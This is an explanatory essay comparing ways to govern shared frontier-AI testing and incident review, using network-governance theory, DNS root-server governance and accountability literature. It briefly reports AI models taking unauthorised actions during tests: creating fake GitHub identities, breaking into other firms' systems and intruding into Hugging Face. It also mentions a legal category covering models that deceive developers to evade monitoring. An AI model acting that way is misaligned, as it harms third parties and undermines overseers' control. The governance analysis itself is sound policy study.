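# How to organise shared oversight of AI testing and incident review: overlapping committees, single coordinators and the forms between them

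## Shared AI testing and incident review: what they are and who does them

Shared testing is the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) models by several organisations that supply or rely on the same tests, tools, access or results. Incident review examines an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have, to find the causes and prevent a repeat. Both mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The companies that build these models still do much of the testing, but government institutes and independent evaluators also take part. An oversight body is an organisation or committee that sets, runs or checks tests, or reviews incidents, for more than one party. Shared oversight can take the form of committees with members in common, a single coordinator, an industry body under government supervision, or separate bodies for separate functions.

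### What a test needs

A test of a frontier model starts with a question, such as whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Testers write tasks to help answer the question, run the model on them many times and grade the results.

Testers first need access to the model. The narrowest kind is through the application programming interface (API), which a customer's software uses to send requests to a model and receive answers. Deeper access includes the weights (the numbers set by training) and the machines that run the model. The European Union's AI Act mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules for applying the Act specify that these include weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider's own employees have. The campaign group Future of Life Institute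 (2026) welcomed the draft because tests through an API alone can miss some serious risks. Testers may also want a model without its safeguards, since a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have done the dangerous thing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said in May 2026 that developers frequently supply such versions.

Tests also consume computing power. The companies that work with METR, a non-profit evaluator, give it tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. Test questions have to stay out of training data, or a high score may reflect memory more than skill. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a platform with exclusive data for grading models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Specialists are also needed to write and grade tasks in chemistry, biology or computer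 security.

Testing needs security because an unreleased model is valuable and may be dangerous in the wrong hands, and because the test itself can go wrong. During cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the software site GitHub (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards.

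Few evaluators can pay for all this alone. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the companies pay into a common fund. Scarce expertise is another reason to share. A round-up from the AI Security Institute summarises its French counterpart's advice that evaluators short of time, compute, access and experts should first establish which decision the test will inform. Companies also have their own reasons to involve outsiders. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, says outsiders can confirm a company's own findings, provide a more independent method and add expertise.

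Evaluators' results also need to be comparable. If two evaluators test the same model with different prompts, tools and computing budgets, their scores may differ, and nobody can tell how far each score reflects the model rather than the method. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. However, an error in a common test misleads everybody who relies on it.

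### What an incident review adds

Tests before release can only cover failures that somebody thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists three things they miss: behaviour that emerges only in use, deliberate attacks, and uses the developer did not foresee. An incident review starts from what happened and traces it back to a cause. It needs logs of what the system did and records of who approved what, because the cause may be a decision rather than the model.

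*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts as incidents both events that did harm and near misses, which could have done harm but did not. Older high-risk industries routinely collect near misses because they offer lessons without the harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for sharing incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

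Laws also differ on whether developers must report events that have not yet caused harm. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report a "serious incident" within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, but its definition mostly covers harm that has already occurred. California's law gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also covers some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted California's definition.

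One company seldom has all the facts about an AI incident, because the signs may appear at a cloud provider, a business partner or a firm that built a product on the model. Automated monitors also miss a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Similarly, in the US records of aircraft striking wildlife, which Wei and Heim discuss, most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%.

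A case from August 2026 shows why it helps to review incidents across companies. Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and broken into another firm's systems. The outside testing company Irregular had misconfigured the test environment. Nolan reported that Irregular described the error as the same type that Anthropic, another developer, had disclosed a week earlier. If each company had reviewed only its own incident, each could have attributed the mistake to bad luck.

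Reviews can aim at learning or at accountability, but these aims conflict. Wei and Heim found that systems with both aims are rare, because people who fear a fine are reluctant to report voluntarily. They suggest that pursuing both may require separate systems.

### Who decides

Testing and review raise the same four decisions. The first is which models and risks to test, or which events to examine. The second is what access to grant to the model, the logs and the staff. The third is what to publish, since openness carries risks. Canada's institute, in a piece that the AI Security Institute summarises, argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold test data on weapons and details of successful attacks on safeguards. The fourth is who must fix a fault and who checks that they did. Inside one company a manager can make all four decisions, but a group of independent organisations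 has no such person unless it appoints one.

The public administration paper *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) distinguishes three forms of governance for networks, which it defines as groups of three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal as well as their own goals. To see how these forms differ, suppose that three AI companies, two government institutes and two independent evaluators agree to test the companies' new models together.

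Under **shared governance**, the seven members run the group themselves. Each sends a representative to a regular meeting, where they decide which model to test next, who gets access and what to publish. One of the institutes may keep the minutes, but nobody represents the group as a whole. If a company objects to releasing a result, the other members can only try to persuade it.

Under a **lead organisation**, one member takes charge. Suppose it is the larger institute, which already owns a secure computing facility. It sets the timetable, negotiates access and issues the report, and still tests models itself. The other six deal mainly with the institute rather than with one another.

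The third form is a **network administrative organisation**, an eighth body that the members set up, or a government imposes, solely to run the group. The institutes and evaluators still do the testing. The organisation's director and staff handle contracts, schedules and disputes, and a board drawn from the members decides strategy. The organisation can be as small as one person, and it can be a non-profit even when its members are profit-making, as in two networks of wood-processing firms that Provan and Kenis cite.

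A single coordinator, meaning one named organisation that directs the joint work and answers for its result, could take either of the last two forms. The choice matters in AI testing because a lead organisation has its own tests, and perhaps its own models, at stake. Provan and Kenis also allow for mixed forms, including networks whose members divide the governing among several subgroups with no one organisation in charge. Committees with overlapping membership are one such arrangement.

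### Which form suits which group

In this theory, the right form depends on four conditions. The first is how widely trust is shared across the group, where trust means a willingness to be vulnerable to others because one expects well of them. The second is the number of participants, because *n* members form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so seven members have 21 relationships to look after and twenty have 190. The third is agreement on goals, which is distinct from trust because organisations can trust each other and still want different things. The fourth is the need for network-level skills, such as quality control, conflict resolution or dealing with a funder, which perhaps no member has. Provan and Kenis match the forms to the conditions as follows.

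| Form | Trust | Participants | Agreement on goals | Need for network-level skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the leader | Moderate number | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Network administrative organisation | Moderate; members monitor the body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

The imagined group of seven fits none of the rows neatly. Provan and Kenis expect shared governance to work best with fewer than six to eight members, so the group is at the limit. The three companies compete, so they are wary of sharing information even when they share a purpose. They want to release models quickly and the institutes want time to test them, so agreement on goals is moderate at best. These conditions favour a lead organisation, but secure handling of unreleased models and a common test method require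 a great deal of skill, which favours a separate body. Provan and Kenis predict that the worse a form fits the conditions, the more likely it is to fail or be replaced by another.

Each form also has three tensions to manage. The first is between efficiency and inclusion. If all seven members must approve every test, a model may be on sale before they agree, and over time a few willing members end up doing most of the work. A lead organisation is faster, but the others may lose interest as the work shifts towards the leader's needs. A separate body balances the two better, though it also favours efficiency.

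The group needs both internal and external legitimacy. The companies must believe that cooperating with rivals is worthwhile, and outsiders, such as a parliament, must be able to treat the group as a credible whole. Shared governance works better for the members, while a lead organisation works better for outsiders. A separate body tends to address one kind of legitimacy at a time and may turn to the other only after a crisis. The last trade-off is between flexibility and stability. Under shared governance, the seven members can change their arrangements at the next meeting, which suits a short project. Both centralised forms provide the continuity needed for comparisons over several years.

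For a designer of AI oversight, this scheme is a good guide to whether a group will hold together but a weaker guide to whether it will find faults. Many of Provan and Kenis's examples are health services, social services and business alliances, where members work side by side to serve clients. In AI testing some members inspect the others, and a group in which everyone trusts everyone may be bad at uncovering problems. Provan and Kenis also offered the scheme as a set of propositions, drawn from the literature and their own observation, and noted an absence of empirical research on the three tensions. *Modes of Network Governance Revisited*, a later review of studies that build on their work, found that researchers had widely adopted the vocabulary but that the theory still needed development and testing.

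### Who does the work in December 2026

The main government tester in the United States is CAISI, which is part of NIST and is the industry's primary point of contact for testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, having already completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so all five major US developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Participation is voluntary, and CAISI then had no permanent basis in law. Britain, Canada, France and Singapore also have institutes, and some national institutes have run joint testing exercises.

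In August 2026, the White House and leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Nolan reported that a developer can hand over a closed model for up to 30 days before release, and that various officials review it with no single agency in charge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping the text private on 10 September. Smaller developers complained that they could not tell which models the framework covered. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a rival bill, argued that a civilian agency open to questions should do the work.

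Among non-profit evaluators, METR has gone furthest in testing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they also supplied private information, such as how they use the models in-house. METR applied the same process to all four competitors, as a pilot and with their consent. The *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions.

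The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, publishes accounts of how its members use outside assessors. There are plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, an industry body that government would supervise, and laws on independent verification organisations, which would check AI systems under a licence or official designation. Regulators hold the compulsory powers. The European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that state law requires.

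### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It followed several cases in which companies' models had broken into outside systems, including OpenAI's intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Under the accord, each company is to adopt internal controls on its models, empower an internal team to check them, hire an independent external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure faults are fixed. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord is voluntary, though it states that writing the steps into law may make sense later.

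The accord had no timetable until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is softer, as the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day, according to the White House (quoted in CNA, 2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

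Each company takes on these duties separately, and the accord creates no joint body. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was considering a board of about ten people to watch over AI safety. The companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices is the only collective element and the closest the accord comes to shared governance, but the government institutes and evaluators have no stated role in it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no single test method. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The six companies could therefore hire six auditors with different methods, and the accord makes nobody responsible for comparing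 their findings.

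## The case for several committees with members in common

Separate oversight bodies can compare their findings without merging if they share some members. For example, a scientist might sit on both a committee that designs tests of AI models and one that reviews incidents. If the incident committee learns that two developers had similar misconfigured test environments, as Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026, the scientist can warn the testing committee the same week.

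Supporters like this arrangement because shared members carry information between committees without a central office. Each committee keeps its own expertise and constituency, so computer security specialists need not defer to biologists, and independent evaluators need not speak for the companies. The parties can add a committee when a new risk appears, or close one that has done its job, without reorganising the others. No party has to submit to another, which matters when the parties are competing companies or sovereign states.

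### Linking pins and polycentric governance

The psychologist Rensis Likert used the term "linking pin" in *New Patterns of Management* (1961) for a person who belongs to two groups in an organisation. A department head, for example, leads a team of section heads and also belongs to a division manager's team. The department head takes the section heads' problems to the division manager's team and brings decisions back.

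Likert thought that this worked only if the linking person had influence in both groups. He drew on Donald Pelz's research at a large electricity company, which found that supervisors who sided with their employees tended to have more satisfied staff, but only if they also had influence with their own bosses. By the same logic, a liaison whom the second committee ignores is of little use. Likert also warned against relying on a single link. However, he studied organisations with a chief executive who could settle disputes, and his links mostly ran up and down one hierarchy. He did not show that shared members can hold together independent organisations, let alone rivals.

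The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which several formally independent centres of decision-making take account of one another without a chief executive over them. In the early 1970s her team compared Indianapolis neighbourhoods that had small independent police departments with similar neighbourhoods served by the large city force. Residents with the small departments generally reported better service. Later work in other American cities found that small and medium-sized departments did well at patrolling, while crime laboratories and radio communications benefited from a larger scale, so the best size depended on the task.

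In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. The larger successful systems had several layers of organisation, and the people who monitored use were users themselves or answered to them. This is good evidence that order doesn't require a single authority, but it doesn't show that shared committee members create the order, and Ostrom rejected cure-alls. Farmers can also see when a neighbour takes too much water, whereas a fault in an AI model may stay hidden from everyone outside the company that built it.

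### Two AI proposals and what the UN set up

AI proposals have used committees with shared members for scientific assessment rather than testing. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded that no single body could get countries to agree on what the risks are, because the requirements conflict. Governments accept findings more readily if they help to write them, but their involvement slows the work and may dilute it. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, representatives of 195 governments approve each summary line by line, and the whole process typically takes five to seven years.

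Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The United Nations (UN) would produce a broad one with governments closely involved, while independent scientists under a different host would write a narrower annual report on advanced AI. The two bodies could offer each other membership or observer status, and share advisers, experts or staff. But Pouget and colleagues warned against "excessive entanglement". The annual report could come out late if it had to wait for the UN, and the scientists could lose their independence under pressure to make the findings match. The UN could alienate some governments if it relied too heavily on the scientists' report. A few shared people can explain one report to the writers of the other, but if most of the writers are the same, the second report provides little independent check on the first.

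Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, applied the device inside a single organisation. Their plan, written for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, had a council of 40 governments, a committee of 15 to 20 experts, and four working groups. A member of the expert committee would chair each working group and bring its findings to the committee, which would write the annual report. These chairs would be linking pins in almost exactly Likert's sense. They would also sit on the committee that approved their own groups' reports by a two-thirds vote. As a safeguard, working groups could publish drafts before the committee considered them, which would make it hard for a chair to suppress a finding.

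In August 2025 the UN General Assembly chose a simpler design. It created one panel of 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, without the proposed council of governments or a separate expert committee. The independent report has continued as the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. So there are two assessments, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but they recommended a larger role for governments in the UN's. Neither proposal provides evidence of how linked committees work in practice.

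### Who runs the internet's root name servers

The internet's root name servers do provide such a record. When someone types a web address, software called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address in the domain name system. If the resolver doesn't know where to find names ending in .org, it asks a root server. Root servers hold the root zone, which lists every such ending and the servers responsible for it.

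Twelve organisations run the root servers, and none of them is in charge. Jon Postel, who administered the internet's early names and numbers, recruited operators informally in the late 1980s, without contracts or payments, as Huston recounts in *The Governance of the Root of the DNS* (2025). The number of server names stopped at 13 because no more would fit into one reply of the size every system could accept. Operators now run more than 2,000 copies of the servers in many places and still meet their own costs.

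Other organisations decide what the root zone contains. The main one is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that coordinates the naming system. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a technical standards body, sets the format of the records. The company Verisign produces the finished zone under an agreement with ICANN, and also runs two of the 13 named servers.

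The operators and ICANN meet in the Root Server System Advisory Committee (RSSAC), which advises ICANN's board and has no formal authority. RSSAC's minutes for May 2026 list operators as varied as NASA, the University of Maryland, the Swedish organisation Netnod and ICANN itself. RSSAC's *Operational Procedures* (2026) sets out the committee's links to other bodies.

| Seat | Who chooses the person | Conditions |
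|---|---|---|
| Operators' seats on RSSAC | Each of the 12 operators | One vote per operator; an alternate can stand in |
| Seats for the root zone's administrator and for Verisign as its producer | Each organisation | No vote |
| Liaisons to RSSAC from the Internet Architecture Board and ICANN's security committee | The sending body; RSSAC confirms | No vote |
| RSSAC's liaison to ICANN's board | RSSAC, from the operators' representatives | Three-year terms, at most two in a row; ICANN's own representatives may not serve |
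| RSSAC's liaison to the Root Zone Evolution Review Committee (RZERC) | RSSAC, from its wider pool of volunteer experts | Two-year terms, at most two in a row unless nobody else stands |

### How changes are agreed

Nobody can order the whole system to change. To add a new domain ending to the root zone, ICANN's community first agrees on a policy. ICANN's affiliate then processes the change, Verisign produces the new zone, and the operators publish it unchanged. But each operator chooses its own equipment, software and security measures, so improvements can spread unevenly. For example, signed routing records make it harder to divert a server's traffic. The operators' *IETF125 Virtual Public Agenda*, from March 2026, lists them for eight of the 13 server names. One operator was researching them, and four names had no entry.

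Changes to the architecture of the internet's root zone used to be harder because no committee was responsible for them. *Independent Review of the ICANN Root Server System Advisory Committee (RSSAC)* (Chapin, Reid and Strutt, 2018) cites an interviewee who said it took years to list the root servers' IPv6 addresses in the root zone, although every server already had one. ICANN created the Root Zone Evolution Review Committee (RZERC) in 2016 to consider such changes, and the older committees carried on as before. This supports the claim that a network can add a committee without rebuilding the rest, though some RSSAC members weren't sure what RZERC was for, and one suggested merging the two committees.

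### What has worked

At ICANN's *Joint Meeting* (2026) with RSSAC, ICANN's chief executive Kurtis Lindqvist, a former root server operator, said that the root server system as a whole had 100% uptime. A board member credited the twelve different organisations and architectures with reducing the danger of hidden dependencies. The operators also compare their hardware and software so that they don't all depend on the same product.

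This record supports independent operators more than shared committee seats, because RSSAC gives advice and doesn't run servers, and operators coordinate their work in separate meetings three times a year. Better evidence on the seats comes from Chapin and colleagues, who interviewed 48 people and surveyed 39. They found that RSSAC's liaison to the board worked particularly well. Relations with ICANN's security committee were also good, helped by a liaison and by people who belonged both to that committee and to RSSAC's pool of experts. The organisation for country-code registries, which run endings such as .uk, had no regular contact with RSSAC. The organisation's messages had to go through the board, and RSSAC did not appear to listen to its concerns. This comparison fits the supporters' claim, although it rests on people's impressions, and good relations may lead to liaison seats as well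 as result from them.

The example is also an easier case than AI oversight, because all twelve operators agree that their job is to publish an accurate copy of one file, and users would soon notice if they failed. AI companies compete over the models that an oversight body would test, and experts disagree about what a good test is.

### Why the operators asked for clearer accountability

Despite this success, RSSAC began work on a new form of governance in 2015. ICANN's *Presenting the Functional Model for Root Server System Governance* (2026) records the questions behind it: who held the operators accountable and for what, how they ensured continuity of service, and who their stakeholders were. The operators tried to answer these questions themselves in RSSAC037, *A Proposed Governance Model for the DNS Root Server System*, published in June 2018. It proposed five new functions to make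 the system more accountable and transparent.

The arrangement had serious gaps: no procedure for adding an operator or removing one that performed badly, and no secure source of money as demand grew. Chapin and colleagues found that RSSAC's members couldn't agree on whom the committee served, so they couldn't say to whom it should answer. One interviewee imagined ICANN trying to explain to the US Congress why it had no control over the operators. Shared seats gave ICANN and the operators a way to talk, but nobody had the power to act if an operator failed.

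The operators still wanted to keep their independence. In its 2019 statement on operator independence, RSSAC insisted that they remain independent of one another and of any overarching organisation, government or community. This was meant to prevent capture, since a single body with power over all the operators could use the system for its own purposes.

### Where the reform stands

ICANN's board decided in November 2019 to convene a working group, which ICANN re-formed in 2022. Its members came from all twelve root server operators, the registries and technical bodies. Verd (2026), in *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*, counted 59 teleconferences, four workshops and ten ICANN meetings over nearly four years. The group approved its final report by consensus on 18 February 2026.

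The report proposes a council with twelve seats for operators, twelve for registries and three for liaisons. The council would start with a secretariat and no authority. It would then work out how to monitor performance, handle finances, and appoint or remove operators. It could use those powers only in a third phase, after the members had agreed on key milestones. The report leaves the council to write the removal process and ICANN to settle long-term funding.

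Board chair Tripti Sinha thanked the group three days after receiving the report but gave no date for a decision (Sinha, 2026, *Root Server System Governance Working Group Final Report and Deliverables*). ICANN's *Rec 3*, a page that tracks RSSAC's advice, lists the decision as pending while staff draw up an implementation plan. The board has also yet to decide on RSSAC's request for a cost estimate, although RSSAC (2018) expected the estimate to take no more than six months. RSSAC's minutes for June 2026, eight years after the original proposal, record no updates on the reform. Its July minutes list a joint session with the board scheduled for 20 October.

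Huston, who was an IETF liaison to the working group, thinks the operators' direct participation made anything beyond the status quo infeasible. He would rather have resolvers keep their own verified copies of the root zone, to reduce reliance on the twelve operators. Netnod, itself an operator, objected to leaving the control mechanisms until later. ICANN's security committee, SSAC (2025), supported the model as a foundation but wanted more detail. Huston accepts that stronger proposals may not have been possible, since the bodies that could legitimately make them did not yet exist. Still, the delay is a warning for AI oversight, because rules for expelling a member or enforcing a test are easier to agree on at the start than after every member has grown used to having a veto.

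### Shared members as overloaded gatekeepers

Links between committees depend on people with limited time. An RSSAC speaker reminded governments' representatives in March 2026 that the members "all have a day job" running servers (ICANN's *GAC Meeting with the RSSAC*, 2026). At the joint meeting with the board that month, Sinha asked whether RSSAC had a group studying how AI might affect the root servers, and RSSAC's chair, Jeff Osborn, said it did not. He had kept the committee's other work light because many of the same people had been working on the governance reform. The country-code registries' organisation appointed one member of the reform group in 2022 for a one-year term, and he was still reporting on its work in February 2026 (ccNSO, 2026). If the board approves the new council, that organisation will have six seats to fill.

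A busy link can also become a gatekeeper. RSSAC's chair decides whether an outsider's question to the operators is well formed, and the committee may combine or anonymise the answers before it replies. In AI oversight, the equivalent would be one overworked specialist who decides which incidents the testing committee hears about, and the committee would have no way of knowing if the specialist left something out.

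Organisations usually respond with alternates, a second link or paid staff. RSSAC may appoint an alternate for its liaison to the committee that monitors the root zone administrator's service. ICANN also provides staff and travel money, which Chapin and colleagues found had improved the quality of work and attendance. But this support weakens the claim that committees with shared members need no central office, because volunteers supply the expertise while ICANN's employees keep the records, arrange the meetings and remember what happened before. ICANN has also reduced the work by pausing some regular reviews, partly because of community workload (CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures*), but this also reduces scrutiny.

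### Members who review their own decisions

Overlap also means that members may have to review their own work. A scientist who approved a test may later help to investigate an incident that the test should have prevented, and may be slow to blame the test. In 2018, five of RZERC's nine members also sat on RSSAC. Most of the people Chapin and colleagues consulted thought the overlap healthy, because shared members understood both committees. But it is hard for a committee to offer an independent view when most of its members also sit on the other. The governance reform raises the same concern. The root server operators developed the original proposal, all had seats on the group that revised it, and would hold 12 of the 24 voting seats on the new council. ICANN's chief executive and board chair, who will help to decide the matter, are both former operators.

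**Recusal** means members step aside when a committee considers their earlier work. It deals directly with the conflict but removes the people who know most about the subject. If all five shared members had stepped aside from an RZERC decision, only four members would have remained. In a milder version, they answer questions but leave before the vote, though their answers may still influence the result.

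**Term limits** bring in people with no past decisions to defend, but they work badly when the pool of candidates is small. Chapin and colleagues noted that few people work on root operations at the twelve operators and some of the most experienced would soon retire. RSSAC therefore has no limit on how long an operator's representative can serve, and it waives the term limit for some liaisons when nobody else stands. AI oversight would face a similar shortage in fields such as biological weapons, where few people have both the knowledge and the necessary clearance.

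**Caps on seats** stop one person or organisation from holding too many posts. RSSAC's chair cannot also be vice-chair or liaison to the board, and the chair and vice-chair must come from different operators. Such rules require more volunteers, which makes the overload harder to relieve. Caps on whole organisations can also make it harder to separate chairing from advocacy. Chapin and colleagues found that organisations with several roles could more easily have one person chair a meeting and another argue their case, whereas a chair from an organisation with a single seat had to do both.

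## The case for one coordinator who answers for the result

When the same few people choose the tests, run them and review the failures, outsiders may struggle to tell whom to hold to account. Appointing a single coordinator is meant to make that clear. Supporters can argue that the coordinator would have to explain a failure, and would therefore have a reason to prevent the next one. Their case doesn't depend on the coordinator testing models better than a group of committees would.

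### What it means to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people often call an institution accountable when they mean that it is well run. Publishing minutes or test results doesn't meet Bovens's definition, because no particular forum has to examine them.

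The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An audit office usually can't force a ministry to stop wasting money, but parliament can act on its report. Bovens required only that some consequence be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information. Questioning can change conduct even without a formal penalty. *Congress in the Administrative State* reports that infractions were 18.5% less likely to recur if Congress held an oversight hearing on them. But Congress also controls agencies' budgets, so its questions carry an implied threat.

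Suppose a shared test misses a dangerous capability and clears a new AI model, and two months later criminals use the model to break into a water company's control system. Four committees had divided the work of testing. One chose which risks to test for, one wrote the tasks, one negotiated access to the model and one approved the report.

A parliament that wants an explanation must first decide which committee should answer for the test. The risk committee listed hacking as a risk. The task committee wrote tasks for a model without safeguards, but the access committee accepted a version with its safeguards on, and the report committee summarised the results correctly. Each committee can give a true account of its own work, but none of these accounts explains why the whole test failed. If parliament asks why nobody noticed the mismatch, each chair can reply that this was another committee's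 responsibility. Parliament may end up criticising all four committees or none. It would also find it hard to impose consequences, because most committee members are volunteers who would go back to their regular jobs.

With one coordinator, parliament knows in advance whom to ask if something goes wrong. The coordinator's director approved both the tasks and the access agreement, so he or she has to justify testing a model with its safeguards on. The director can also order staff to produce their records, which no committee chair could demand of the other three committees. If parliament judges the decision bad, it can press for a new test or a new director, or give the work to somebody else.

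The four committees could instead agree to share the blame for any failure. Bovens thought that this collective accountability could suit small bodies of equals, such as cabinets. In larger groups it is unfair, because it treats a statistician who processed the figures the same as the director who ordered the fraud. A volunteer who wrote chemistry tasks is unlikely to accept blame for somebody else's access agreement.

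### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought that blaming the person at the top distorts the idea of responsibility, and so does blaming the whole group. He preferred to judge individuals by what they caused and what they chose.

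The hardest cases have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the tasks in the failed test were also too easy, so that either the tasks or the limited access alone would have hidden the capability. Each committee can say that its own mistake made no difference, because the test would have failed anyway. If this excuse works for one committee, it works for both, and nobody is responsible. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, avoided this result by counting a mistake as a cause if it would have made the difference without the other.

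A large failure can do more harm than the individual mistakes behind it seem to add up to. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, therefore proposed naming particular people in advance to watch over an organisation's structure and correct its defects. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. He criticised the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals. In its report, the commission cited a "failure of imagination" and stated that "information was not shared", which gave reformers little idea whose job needed to change.

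Thompson's remedy supports clear duties more than a single organisation. He acknowledged that it means "creating more hands", though with more precise responsibilities, and each of the four committees could have its own overseer. A coordinator has the advantage when the fault lies between committees, like the mismatch between tasks and access, because nobody else is responsible for that gap. But a coordinator's work is also divided among many people, and its director can explain a failure only if the staff kept good records.

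Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* makes a similar complaint about oversight within companies. It criticises a consultancy for recommending at least seven bodies to oversee a firm's use of AI, arguing that members of each would assume the others had checked the work properly. This is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece without data, and it accepts that hospitals and banks may benefit from extra friction.

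AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, involve more companies. One may build the model, another the product, and a third may deploy it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that none of these companies has a complete view of the risks. They suggest that the EU AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the EU's AI Act.

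### Several principals and one testing team

Economists have a separate argument, which is about effort more than blame. They call whoever wants a task done the principal and whoever does it the agent. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) studied what happens when several principals each offer rewards to the same agent. In their model, the principals can see the results but not what the agent did. AI testing is often like this, because a report that a model is safe looks the same whether the testers searched hard or gave up early.

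Bernheim and Whinston proved that, whatever the agent does, the combined rewards bring it about at the lowest possible cost, though the agent may still do the wrong thing. Separate principals reliably do as well as a united group only when a united group could get the ideal action at the ideal cost, meaning that the agent's hidden effort would cause no loss.

A simple calculation shows how divided principals can weaken incentives. Suppose that *n* committees together gain *B* from each extra unit of a testing team's effort, and that each pays a bonus in proportion to the team's results. Luck also affects the results and the team dislikes gambling, so steeper bonuses require higher basic pay to make up for the risk. Let *R* measure how costly that risk is, and let *a* be the sum of all the bonus rates. Each committee raises its own rate until the part of its gain that it still keeps equals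 the cost of the added risk, *Ra*. Adding up the committees gives

*B* − *a* = *nRa*, so *a* = *B*/(1 + *nR*).

If *R* is 1, a single coordinator would offer the team half of *B*. Four committees acting separately would together offer only a fifth of it, because each has to cover the full cost of the extra risk but receives only part of the benefit. If luck plays no part, *R* is 0 and the number of committees makes no difference.

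The argument depends on the principals setting their rewards separately. Shareholders disagree about what a company should do, but they settle managers' pay through one procedure, so Bernheim and Whinston treat them as a single principal. Committees that signed one joint contract with the testers would also avoid the problem, without appointing a coordinator.

*Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) studied real overseers by asking US federal administrators and managers how much influence Congress and the White House had over their agency's policy in 2007 and 2008. Of the 6,690 approached, 2,225 answered at least in part, from 128 agencies and bureaus. The more committees an agency dealt with, the less influence its officials said Congress had relative to the White House. A president can act alone, but committees have to agree on a response, and each may leave the work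 to the others. The Department of Homeland Security had 108 committees and subcommittees overseeing it, although the 11 September commission had asked for a single one in each chamber.

This supports the view that dividing oversight weakens it. But the survey recorded officials' perceptions, while one party held Congress and the other the White House. It also measured influence, whereas an AI oversight body mainly needs to find faults. Clinton and colleagues cite other scholars who expect several independent committees to be better at detecting misconduct, which the survey did not test.

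### When every member has a veto

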